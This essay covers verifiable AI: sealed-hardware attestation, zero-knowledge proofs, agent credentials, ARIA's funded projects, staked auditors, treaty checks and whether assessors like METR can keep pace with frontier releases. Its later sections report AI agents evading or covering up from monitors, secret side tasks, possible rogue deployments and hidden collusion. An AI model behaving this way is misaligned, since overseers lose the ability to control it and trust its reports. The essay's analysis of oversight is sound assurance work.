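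1. The chip's manufacturer has already put a private key inside the chip and signed a certificate for the matching public key.
2. The lender loads its credit-checking program into the sealed area. The chip calculates the program's hash, called its **measurement**.
3. Maria's agent sends a random number. The chip signs this number together with the measurement and a new public key, whose private half exists only inside the sealed area. The random number stops the lender from reusing an old signature.
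4. Maria's agent checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and compares the measurement with that of the program the two agents agreed on.
5. If both are right, it encrypts the records with the new public key and sends them. Only the program in the sealed area can read them.
6. The program makes its decision, erases the records and the private key, and issues a signed statement that it has done so.

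Maria can rely on the deletion in the last step only because, in the fourth, her agent checked that the program had no instruction to save the records or send them elsewhere. Nobody can prove that no copy of a file exists anywhere, and a lender that once held a readable copy could have saved another. The program's output can still reveal private information about her. If the lender's short explanation mentions payments to a gambling site, that fact remains after the records are deleted, so the agents' policy has to cover the program's output as well as its input.

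Maria's agent also can't tell from a measurement what the program does, only which program is running. Someone has to read the code, confirm that it deletes the records, and publish the matching measurement, then repeat this after every update. A public log of these measurements, like the logs used for web certificates, would make it harder for the lender to run a different version of the program for some borrowers.

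Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from sealed hardware, especially when they had physical access to the machine. ARIA accepts that such hardware offers weaker guarantees than cryptography. It would use the hardware now for low-value deals, or as one protection among several. It would use cryptography when the stakes are higher and either the computation is small or people can wait for the result.

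### How to prove something without showing it

A **zero-knowledge proof** convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why it is true. Suppose Tom is colour-blind and holds two balls that look the same to him. Priya claims that one is red and the other green. Tom puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. Priya says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and if they repeated the test 20 times, her chance of being right every time would be less than one in a million. After 20 right answers, Tom can be almost certain that the colours differ, though he still doesn't know which ball is red.

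Computers can do something similar for a whole calculation. The prover first publishes a commitment, which fixes its secret numbers without revealing them. It then writes each step of the calculation as an equation and combines the equations into polynomials (expressions such as 3x² + 2x + 1) that match only if every step is correct. The checker tests whether they match at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points, so if the checker picks from 2⁶¹ points, its chance of missing a mismatch is less than one in two trillion. The prover mixes in extra random numbers so that its answers reveal nothing else. Many modern designs use some version of this method.

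With such a proof, Maria could show that her bank had signed a statement putting her income above £30,000, without revealing the exact figure. This can make deletion unnecessary, because the lender never gets the records, but it can't establish that the lender deleted anything. The proof depends on the bank's signature, because otherwise Maria could enter any income and produce a valid proof about an invented number.

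### What proofs cost for AI

According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), anyone can check a proof about an AI model's answer in milliseconds to seconds, and systems already exist that produce such proofs for a language model's answers and for individual steps of its fine-tuning. The obstacle is the time the AI provider needs to produce the proof.

Those times are falling. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports producing a certificate for the outcome of a language model's training in 41 to 59 seconds, after a separate step that commits to the model's weights. An auditor can check the certificate, a proof of about 17 to 20 mebibytes, in under half a second. But the tests used models of realistic dimensions filled with synthetic numbers, so these benchmarks don't show how long it would take to certify a real company's training run.

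Two of the earlier systems in the comparison have to prove each step of training. If one step took a minute to prove, 100,000 steps would take 69 days. A certificate of the outcome avoids that work, though it presumably gives an auditor less evidence about the training process. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and *NanoZK* (2026) proves the computation behind an answer one layer at a time, which replaces one very large proof with many smaller ones.

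Specialized chips could speed up proving, but by less than their makers' figures may suggest. If a chip makes one part of the work ten times as fast, and that part takes 60% of the time, the whole proof is only about 2.2 times as fast. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* makes the same point about chips that speed up a single operation, and adds that the prover also has to feed them data.

A lender with a simple scoring formula could probably generate a proof for every applicant. That would be impractical for a company whose chatbot answers millions of questions a day if each proof took even a minute. The company might instead prove a random sample of its answers, as long as it had to commit to all of them before learning which ones the checker would pick.

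### Who an agent belongs to

An **agent identity credential** shows whose agent is on the other end, which attestation does not. It is a signed statement that links the agent's public key to the person or company responsible for it and lists what the agent may do. The credential for the lender's agent might cover loans of up to £20,000 until the end of the year. The agent proves that it holds the matching private key, as a website does. Maria's agent needs a credential too, because otherwise a thief's agent could borrow in her name.

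Software is harder to identify than a person with a passport. An operator can copy an agent and its key, so a thousand copies may act under one name. An operator can also drop an agent with a bad record and start a new one, unless the credential leads back to a person or company that can't change its name so easily. The operator may also replace the model behind a credential the day after the credential is issued. Linking the credential to an attested measurement of the model would expose the change, but every update would then need a new credential. Identifying robots is still at the research stage, and ARIA has funded a short project on their digital identity.

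All this weakens ARIA's hope that agents can deal without intermediaries. Maria's loan depends on a chip manufacturer, a credential issuer and whoever reviewed the lender's program. They are less intrusive than a platform because none needs to see her records. But a careless one could expose every borrower who relied on it, as DigiNotar exposed the users of websites that had never been its customers.

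### What ARIA has paid for so far

The programme has three tracks: the Arena, open-source tools and fundamental research. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven teams in the tools track. One is a Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure, led by Martin Kleppmann of the University of Cambridge and Martin Pompéry of the SINE Foundation. Another Cambridge team is watermarking robots' movements, apparently so that others can confirm which program is controlling a robot. Two more teams have started on theory, including work on "self-proving" models, which learn to produce a checkable proof with each answer.

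The most relevant early result comes from one of the 14 short projects that ran between December 2025 and February 2026. ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* is an interview with Samuele Marro, whose team had agents that didn't trust each other negotiate contracts and turn them into smart contracts. These are programs that carry out an agreement automatically on a blockchain, a shared record that no single participant controls. A smart contract might hold a buyer's money and release it on delivery.

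Marro's claim that such enforcement "cannot be undermined" is too strong. The program will pay when its conditions are met, but a blockchain can't verify that the van delivered the bread, and it will enforce a badly written contract as strictly as a good one. The interview also gives no success rates. It is good evidence that agents can write and enforce contracts, but not that people should let agents do this with their money.

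The Arena should be a harder test. ARIA describes a physical site in the UK where AI agents will run organisations in a small economy, trading, making payments and operating machines, while rival teams earn rewards for finding their weaknesses. The call for proposals set aside £8 million in initial prizes, including £250,000 a quarter for individual challenges and £1 million for each season's winner. Judges would score agents both on completing their tasks and on respecting their security rules, because an agent could avoid leaking anything by refusing every deal.

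ARIA first planned to open the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to open it in early 2027. Until then, the tools will not undergo the live attacks that ARIA considers necessary for making them secure. Even a defence that survives the Arena may fail against a thief who stands to gain £50 million, because the teams attacking it there compete for a share of only £250,000.

### Whether coordination can come before alignment

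ARIA's boldest claim is that it can separate coordination from alignment. This is true of the tools. Attestation works the same way for an honest lender and a dishonest one because it checks a program, not anyone's motives.

The main objection is that a proof shows which program ran, not whether its decisions were good. Suppose the lender's model gives lower scores to everyone from one part of town. The lender could run the program it promised, delete every record on time and prove both, while turning down people who would have repaid. Deleting the records would also protect the lender, because an auditor would need them to find unfair refusals.

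Supporters can reply that binding commitments limit what a bad agent can do. ARIA has in mind agents that verifiably erase their memory or give up some of their options. If a system outside an agent's control caps its spending at £500, the agent can cost its owner at most £500, even if it is malicious. People already trade this way when they buy a house. The buyer's solicitor holds the money until the sale goes through, so the buyer doesn't need to know whether the seller is a decent person.

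This is a good reply for harms that somebody can name in advance. It works less well where an agent has discretion, as with Baier's babysitter and the purple nursery. Maria's agent could keep every commitment and still choose a lender charging 19% over one charging 12%, because it misunderstood her or because the 19% lender had paid the agent's maker. Requiring the agent to always take the lowest rate would prevent this, but she might then get a loan with a heavy penalty for repaying early.

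The separation also fails inside ARIA's own design. Turning Maria's wishes into exact rules is an alignment problem, and the agency asks how to avoid losing control of an agent that has picked up the wrong goal. If her agent wrote "one year" instead of "one hour", the negotiation, the hardware and the final report would all follow the wrong rule exactly as written.

Commitments can also make bad agents more dangerous. Secret agreements between companies to keep prices high often break down because each company can gain by undercutting the others. If agents could bind themselves to the high price, none could undercut the others. ARIA lists such collusion against people as a concern, but it also lists hiding the true nature of a conversation from overseers as a new ability that agents could use. Four British regulators warned in March 2026 that "spontaneous and hidden agentic collusion might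 occur at scale", in a paper quoted in GlobalCapital's *The UK needs better AI governance*. The article treats the Hugging Face attack as an early case of what they feared. But the agents in that attack coordinated through ordinary messages, so denying them cryptography would not have stopped them.

ARIA is therefore right that engineers can build these tools before anyone solves alignment, but whether the tools do more good than harm will depend on the goals of the agents using them.

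### Auditors who stake their own money

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes using similar technology to judge the quality of an AI system's work. Anyone can become an auditor by putting down a deposit and showing that they can do the job. The system breaks a model's written reasoning into small pieces and sends them to different auditors, who may be computer programs, AI models or human experts. The auditors vote, with larger deposits carrying more weight, and a blockchain records the decisions. Honest auditors are supposed to profit and malicious ones to lose money. Since no auditor gets the whole text, the AI company's methods should stay secret.

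The paper uses an invented 58-year-old patient with an irregular heartbeat to show why the reasoning matters. Two models both give him the correct stroke-risk score of 2. One applies each rule to the right fact. The other guesses from a kidney test that he has high blood pressure, although his notes record it, and skips a rule about age. Anyone who checked only the score would pass both models, but the second might get the next patient's score wrong.

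Huang and colleagues claim that the voting guarantees a correct result even if 30% of participants are hostile. In their tests, the system reached 72.4% accuracy, 4% to 18% better than the alternatives. That is progress, but the system was still wrong more than a quarter of the time, which is too often for a hospital to rely on it.

Voting helps most when auditors make different mistakes. If 11 auditors are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right almost 99% of the time. If all 11 use the same AI model and make the same errors, the majority is right only 80% of the time. Paying auditors is also harder when nobody can back-check their answers the way the colleges did in Gujarat. The network can then only compare auditors with each other, so an auditor who spots an error the others missed may appear to be wrong.

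An attacker may also be able to buy enough stake to reach the 30% limit. If honest auditors had staked $10 million altogether, an attacker who added $4.3 million would hold 30% of the total. A company with a multibillion-dollar model to protect could easily afford that. ARIA's tools can establish a narrow fact, such as which program ran, with near-certainty, while staked auditors judge the broader question of whether the reasoning was sound, with much less certainty.

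### Checks between rival states

Governments that signed a treaty on AI would need to reassure each other that they were complying, but none would want to hand over its secrets to do so. Attestation could let a data centre show that its chips were running an approved program. Zero-knowledge proofs could let a state show that a secret model came from an agreed training process, or that it gave certain answers on an agreed test.

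*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies more than 20 ways of checking that large-scale AI development and use comply with rules on models, data and code, and groups these checks into six layers. Layers help because a cheat would have to get past all of them. If each layer caught a violation half the time, and they failed independently, six would catch it about 98% of the time. They would do much worse if all six relied on the same chip. Neither China nor the United States would be likely to accept a signature that depended on the honesty of a manufacturer in the other country. Both might find it easier to agree on the simple sensors that the paper proposes attaching to AI chips to track how much computing the chips do.

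Such measurements can help reveal what a state left out of its declaration. Proofs can't do this, because a state can prove that everything it declared is true and still omit something. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which can provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the declared work accounts for 6.5 million. If the sensors show that the chips were busy all month, inspectors can ask about the other 700,000. They would learn nothing from this about an undeclared second data centre. For the same reason, some checks would miss secret AI operations such as disinformation campaigns or cyberattacks.

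The treaty-grade audits that Brundage and colleagues describe would therefore need inspectors as well as proofs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that many of the ideal technical solutions were not yet feasible, but that physical inspection of data centres could often replace them. This is hopeful, because governments already know how to send inspectors. But the weaker the technical methods are, the more access rivals would have to give each other, and inspectors may see secrets that a cryptographic proof would have hidden.

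## Whether checking can keep pace with capability

Inspections and proofs take time, and a company may release a better model before anyone has finished checking the last one. Epoch AI combines scores from more than 50 tests into an index and records which model has the highest score. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Another 17 models led between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks.

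### How long an assessment takes

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier AI company's internal systems. METR has since done longer and larger studies, two with people from Redwood Research (publication dates from METR's own list and its *Featured Research*).

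| Subject | Work | Published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's monitoring of its agents | One person, three weeks | 26 March |
| Risks from internal models at four companies | February to March | 19 May |
| The attack on Hugging Face | Three people, six days on site | 26 August, six weeks after the attack |
| OpenAI's monitoring of its agents | Two people, three weeks, ending 11 August | 22 October |
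| AI's effect on Anthropic's research | 11 weeks, ending 29 October | 5 November |

The work at OpenAI took three weeks, and the public waited ten weeks to read about it. Some of that delay may have been sensible, since OpenAI needed time to fix the weaknesses before attackers learned about them. Companies can also slow publication by insisting that they approve the text. METR notes that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

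The process behind Anthropic's 11-week study took longer than 11 weeks, because the company had started it "earlier in the year", co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement in ETV Bharat. Meanwhile, Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

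Reviews of a company's own reports can also arrive late. METR published its criticism of Anthropic's February risk report on 8 May. By then two more OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, had taken the lead on Epoch's index.

### A simple model of coverage

Suppose the leading model changes every T weeks, and an assessment starts on the day of release and takes *a* weeks. The leader then has a finished assessment for this share of the time:

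(T − a) / T, or zero if *a* is at least T

If the leading AI system changes every seven weeks and an assessment takes four, the public has a finished assessment for the last three weeks of each lead, or 43% of the time. A two-week assessment would raise this to 71%. An assessment that took seven weeks or more would never be finished before the system lost its lead.

Judging by the release dates and scores in Epoch's table, the six leads that ended between October 2025 and April 2026 lasted 61, 42, 23, 56, 28 and 49 days. If a four-week assessment of each leading model had started at its release, it would have been complete for 37% of the time these models led. A seven-week assessment would have been complete for 7% of that time. An 11-week study like the one at Anthropic would have finished after the lead ended in all six cases.

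Hiring more assessors solves only part of the problem. If each assessment takes 11 weeks and a new leading model appears every seven, a single team falls further behind with every release. Two teams could assess every leading model, but each report would still take 11 weeks. To shorten the wait, assessors have to divide up the work on one model, start earlier or do less.

### What the model leaves out

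The model assumes that testing starts over with every change of leader, which is too pessimistic. Epoch AI counts a new leader whenever the top score rises, however slightly. GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5 as leader by scoring 150.5 against 150.0, although the uncertainty around each score spans at least nine points. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the jumps between leaders have become more frequent but smaller. Much of what a tester learned about GPT-5 probably also applied to GPT-5 Pro, though two models with similar scores can still behave differently.

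Findings about a company last longer than findings about a model. If an agent can switch off the software that monitors it, that matters whichever model the agent runs on. A hospital can also keep using an older model that somebody has already assessed. An 11-week assessment then means using a model that is at least 11 weeks old, which may be a minor drawback.

Assessors can also start before release. With two weeks' early access, a four-week assessment covers 71% of a seven-week lead instead of 43%. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that testers can find obvious weaknesses quickly with basic methods, but need longer to design their tests properly, adapt them to the model and fix mistakes. Longer access gives more accurate results but may delay the release. Coverage doesn't measure how careful a test is, so a company could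 reach 100% with assessments that told the public very little.

In another respect the model is too optimistic, because it counts time only from release. Suppose a company's staff use a new AI model for eight weeks before releasing it, assessors start two weeks before release and take four weeks, and a better model appears seven weeks after release. The assessment covers only the last five of the 15 weeks in which people used the model, or a third. Starting early shortens the time the public uses an unassessed model, but the company's staff still use one for ten weeks.

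AI companies' internal use of their models is now an important part of the risk. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that agents inside AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge (*Progress Report*, 2026). The pace of public releases may also hide how fast companies are improving their models. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its rate of progress hadn't changed, apart from one jump.

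If METR is right that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, checking may get harder. New leading models might appear every three and a half weeks, so a four-week assessment of one would finish after the next had appeared. Or they might appear every seven weeks but differ more from their predecessors, so fewer old findings would still hold. According to Infobae, METR is cautious about the estimate. The tests behind it favour tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

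### How many people do the checking

CNBC reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the leading AI companies employ thousands of people and have raised tens of billions of dollars. METR's recent $71 million in commitments is a large sum for a nonprofit, but it is less than 1% of what those companies have raised. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million.

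Checkers need enough people to cover the important questions, but not as many people as the companies have. METR published at least ten assessments of AI companies or their models between 12 March and 5 November 2026, about one every three and a half weeks, which is impressive for its size. Only two of them were METR's own tests of a single new model before release. The rest covered incidents, monitoring systems and companies' risk reports, which also needed checking.

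METR refuses money from frontier AI companies and can't accept donations from their employees. The rule on employee donations helps protect its independence, but it excludes many of the people who understand the work best and have the most money to give. METR gets a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

A small organisation must also protect the secrets it learns. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to the account it uses for public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. As METR gains access to more unreleased models, it will have to spend more of its budget on security, which will leave less for assessments.

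In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says the real test is whether Anthropic increases the number of embedded researchers as its models become more capable. If the team grew in proportion to METR's time horizon, doubling every 89 days, Anthropic's six evaluators would become about 100 in a year and more than 1,700 in two. Krell didn't propose scaling the team this way, and the work may not grow that fast. But even if the work grows at half that rate, there won't be enough trained people to do it.

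### Using AI to check AI

Automated checking can expand without more trained people, and AI can read far more than people can. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible, partly so that others can repeat them. They also suggest that AI could summarise material too sensitive to show auditors.

AI made it possible to investigate the Hugging Face attack so quickly, but Charnock and colleagues list the need to rely on often unreliable AI agents among the investigation's limitations.

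An unreliable checker can create more work than it saves. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, 100 of them harmful. An AI checker that catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones will flag about 10,090 actions, only 90 of them harmful. At five minutes each, people would need about 840 hours to review one day's flags. If the checker wrongly flagged only one harmless action in 10,000, they would need about 16 hours. In both cases the checker would miss ten harmful actions.

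The checker may also have to be about as capable as the model it checks. In a METR experiment, some agents secretly pursued a second task alongside the one they were given, and another model tried to catch them. Its success rate depended on the relative strength of the two models. This is a problem for anyone checking the most capable model, because every other model is weaker. A second copy of the same model could do the checking, but it might share the original's faults or help to hide them. An older model that people have already assessed would be safer to trust but easier to fool. Outside assessors who can use only public models are at a further disadvantage when companies have stronger ones internally.

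People therefore have to test the checker too. They can plant misconduct and count how much of it the checker finds, or attack the checker directly, as METR did at Anthropic and OpenAI. A company may use the same monitoring system for several models, so people could concentrate on testing that system and leave it to watch the agents. They would have to repeat the tests whenever a stronger model arrived, because planted misconduct tests only for the kinds of deception that people have thought of. METR warned in October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said that companies should protect the tools that record what agents do as carefully as other security-critical systems.

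AI will speed up developers' work as well as assessors'. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's uncertain estimate that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. If AI halved both leads and assessment times, a seven-week lead would shrink to three and a half weeks, a four-week assessment would shrink to two, and coverage would stay at 43%. Coverage could fall, though, because AI can't speed up every part of assessors' work equally. In the OpenAI study, instant testing would have saved three weeks but left the ten-week wait for publication.

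### Checking all the time

Brundage and colleagues want continuous monitoring of whatever changes fast. Charnock and colleagues go further and argue that assessors should work inside AI companies continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or important changes. They want assessors to examine at least how companies monitor their agents, what the agents have permission to do, and whether the models' aims match what people intend.

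The main advantage is that assessors would already have contracts, equipment and a working knowledge of the company when each new model arrived. If they needed only a week to check what was new, coverage of a seven-week lead would rise to 86%, even if their original assessment had taken 11 weeks. They could also retest a weakness after the company claimed to have fixed it, which the researchers in the OpenAI pilot did not do.

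The public would learn of the results more slowly. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter, but at the current pace nearly two new leaders would appear in that time. They also recommend taking serious or unresolved concerns to the company's board, and eventually to a government body. If assessors found that an old conclusion no longer held, a hospital would still need a quick public notice, because it could otherwise rely on that conclusion for up to three months.

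Assessors with continuous access won't necessarily pay constant attention, given the volume of documents that worries Krell. Automated monitoring can help spot changes, but only in what someone has decided to measure. Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge drawbacks for the company, including the staff time required and the risk that assessors accidentally see trade secrets. They suggest that companies supervise the assessors and keep them away from unrelated work, but strict supervision would make unexpected problems harder to find.

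On-site inspection has a long record in nuclear power, banking and meat production, but the evidence for AI comes from a few short projects. Anthropic agreed to the closest thing to a continuous assessment only in October 2026, and nobody knows yet whether METR will find problems there sooner than it would have through three-week visits.

### Slowing down until the checkers catch up

If assessors can't work faster, companies could give them more time. In his September essay, Dario Amodei urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up, Scripps News reports. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. AI company employees also published an open letter asking governments to "pace" frontier development.

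In the simple model, a four-week assessment would cover the leader 75% of the time only if new leaders appeared at least 16 weeks apart, less than half as often as now. With an 11-week assessment, they would have to appear at least 44 weeks apart, almost as rarely as in GPT-4's time. If companies released models less often but improved them just as fast internally, coverage would rise, but the risk inside the companies would stay the same or grow.

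Epoch's scores suggest that a company that slows down alone can make the lead change hands less often, even if a competitor takes it. OpenAI made five of the six models that took the lead between October 2025 and April 2026. If it had released nothing then and its competitors had acted exactly as they did, the lead would have changed three times instead of six. A four-week assessment would then have covered the leading model about two thirds of the time. This calculation is crude, because competitors might have sped up to take advantage of OpenAI's absence or slowed down without pressure from it. OpenAI would also have borne all the disadvantages of a delay that benefited everyone, which is why Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down.

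Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, propose a narrower approach than a general slowdown. If pacing becomes necessary, they would set thresholds for when AI that does AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Above a threshold, the government would encourage companies to move people and computing power from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. This would do less harm than a general slowdown to, for example, a hospital waiting for a better diagnostic tool.

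But someone has to measure whether a company has crossed the threshold, and Fist and colleagues note that much of the best evidence remains inside the companies. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to send the government confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. That would help, but the threshold question is hard to settle. After 11 weeks of studying Anthropic, METR's staff still disagreed about how to read the data. Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded assessors could check whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down, but the promise would have to be specific enough to check.

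Fist and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the harm, especially if governments regulate badly. They worry, for example, that a new regulator could concentrate power in a few companies. Trump objects on economic grounds. CNBC reports that he praised AI executives for "tremendous self-policing" and didn't want to impede an industry that was driving growth and the stock market. Both objections are about whether a slowdown would do more harm than letting the checkers fall behind, and neither shows that the checkers can keep up without a slowdown.

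A slowdown would also be wasted if nobody used the time. Sixteen weeks per model would give METR more time, but its staff of a few dozen could still not examine every important system at every large company. Funding to train and hire assessors would help at any pace, so governments and donors could provide it before anyone settles the argument about slowing down.

### Whether serious users wait for assurance

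Some people may think the gap matters less than these rates suggest, because nobody gives a new model important work immediately. Hospitals and banks test products for months before they buy, and their lawyers and insurers may insist on more testing. If they wait for assurance, an assessment that arrives after 11 weeks is soon enough. Armilla's refusal to insure AI for medical diagnosis fits this view, since a hospital that can't get insurance has a good reason to wait.

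The spending figures suggest that many other buyers aren't waiting for assurance, and that it doesn't control the pace of adoption. Fathom estimates that businesses spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025, more than three times the previous year's total. It says that companies in every major sector are using AI in decisions with financial, legal or clinical consequences, and that standards and independent checks haven't kept up.

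But total spending is a weak test. A bank may spend $10 million on a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours and nothing on one that approves loans. Fathom also says the lack of assurance is already affecting adoption decisions, which implies that some buyers hold back. Fathom campaigns for independent verification, so it has an interest in both claims. A better test would follow a group of hospitals and record how long each waited before using a model on patients, and whether it had seen an independent assessment first.

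The view is most clearly wrong about the AI companies themselves. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's employees claimed twice the productivity gain in the Slack polls that they had reported with an earlier model a few months before. Those guesses are weak evidence of the real gain, but they show how attractive a new model is to the people who build it. They can use it in their research as soon as it works, months before a hospital's purchasing staff hear about it.
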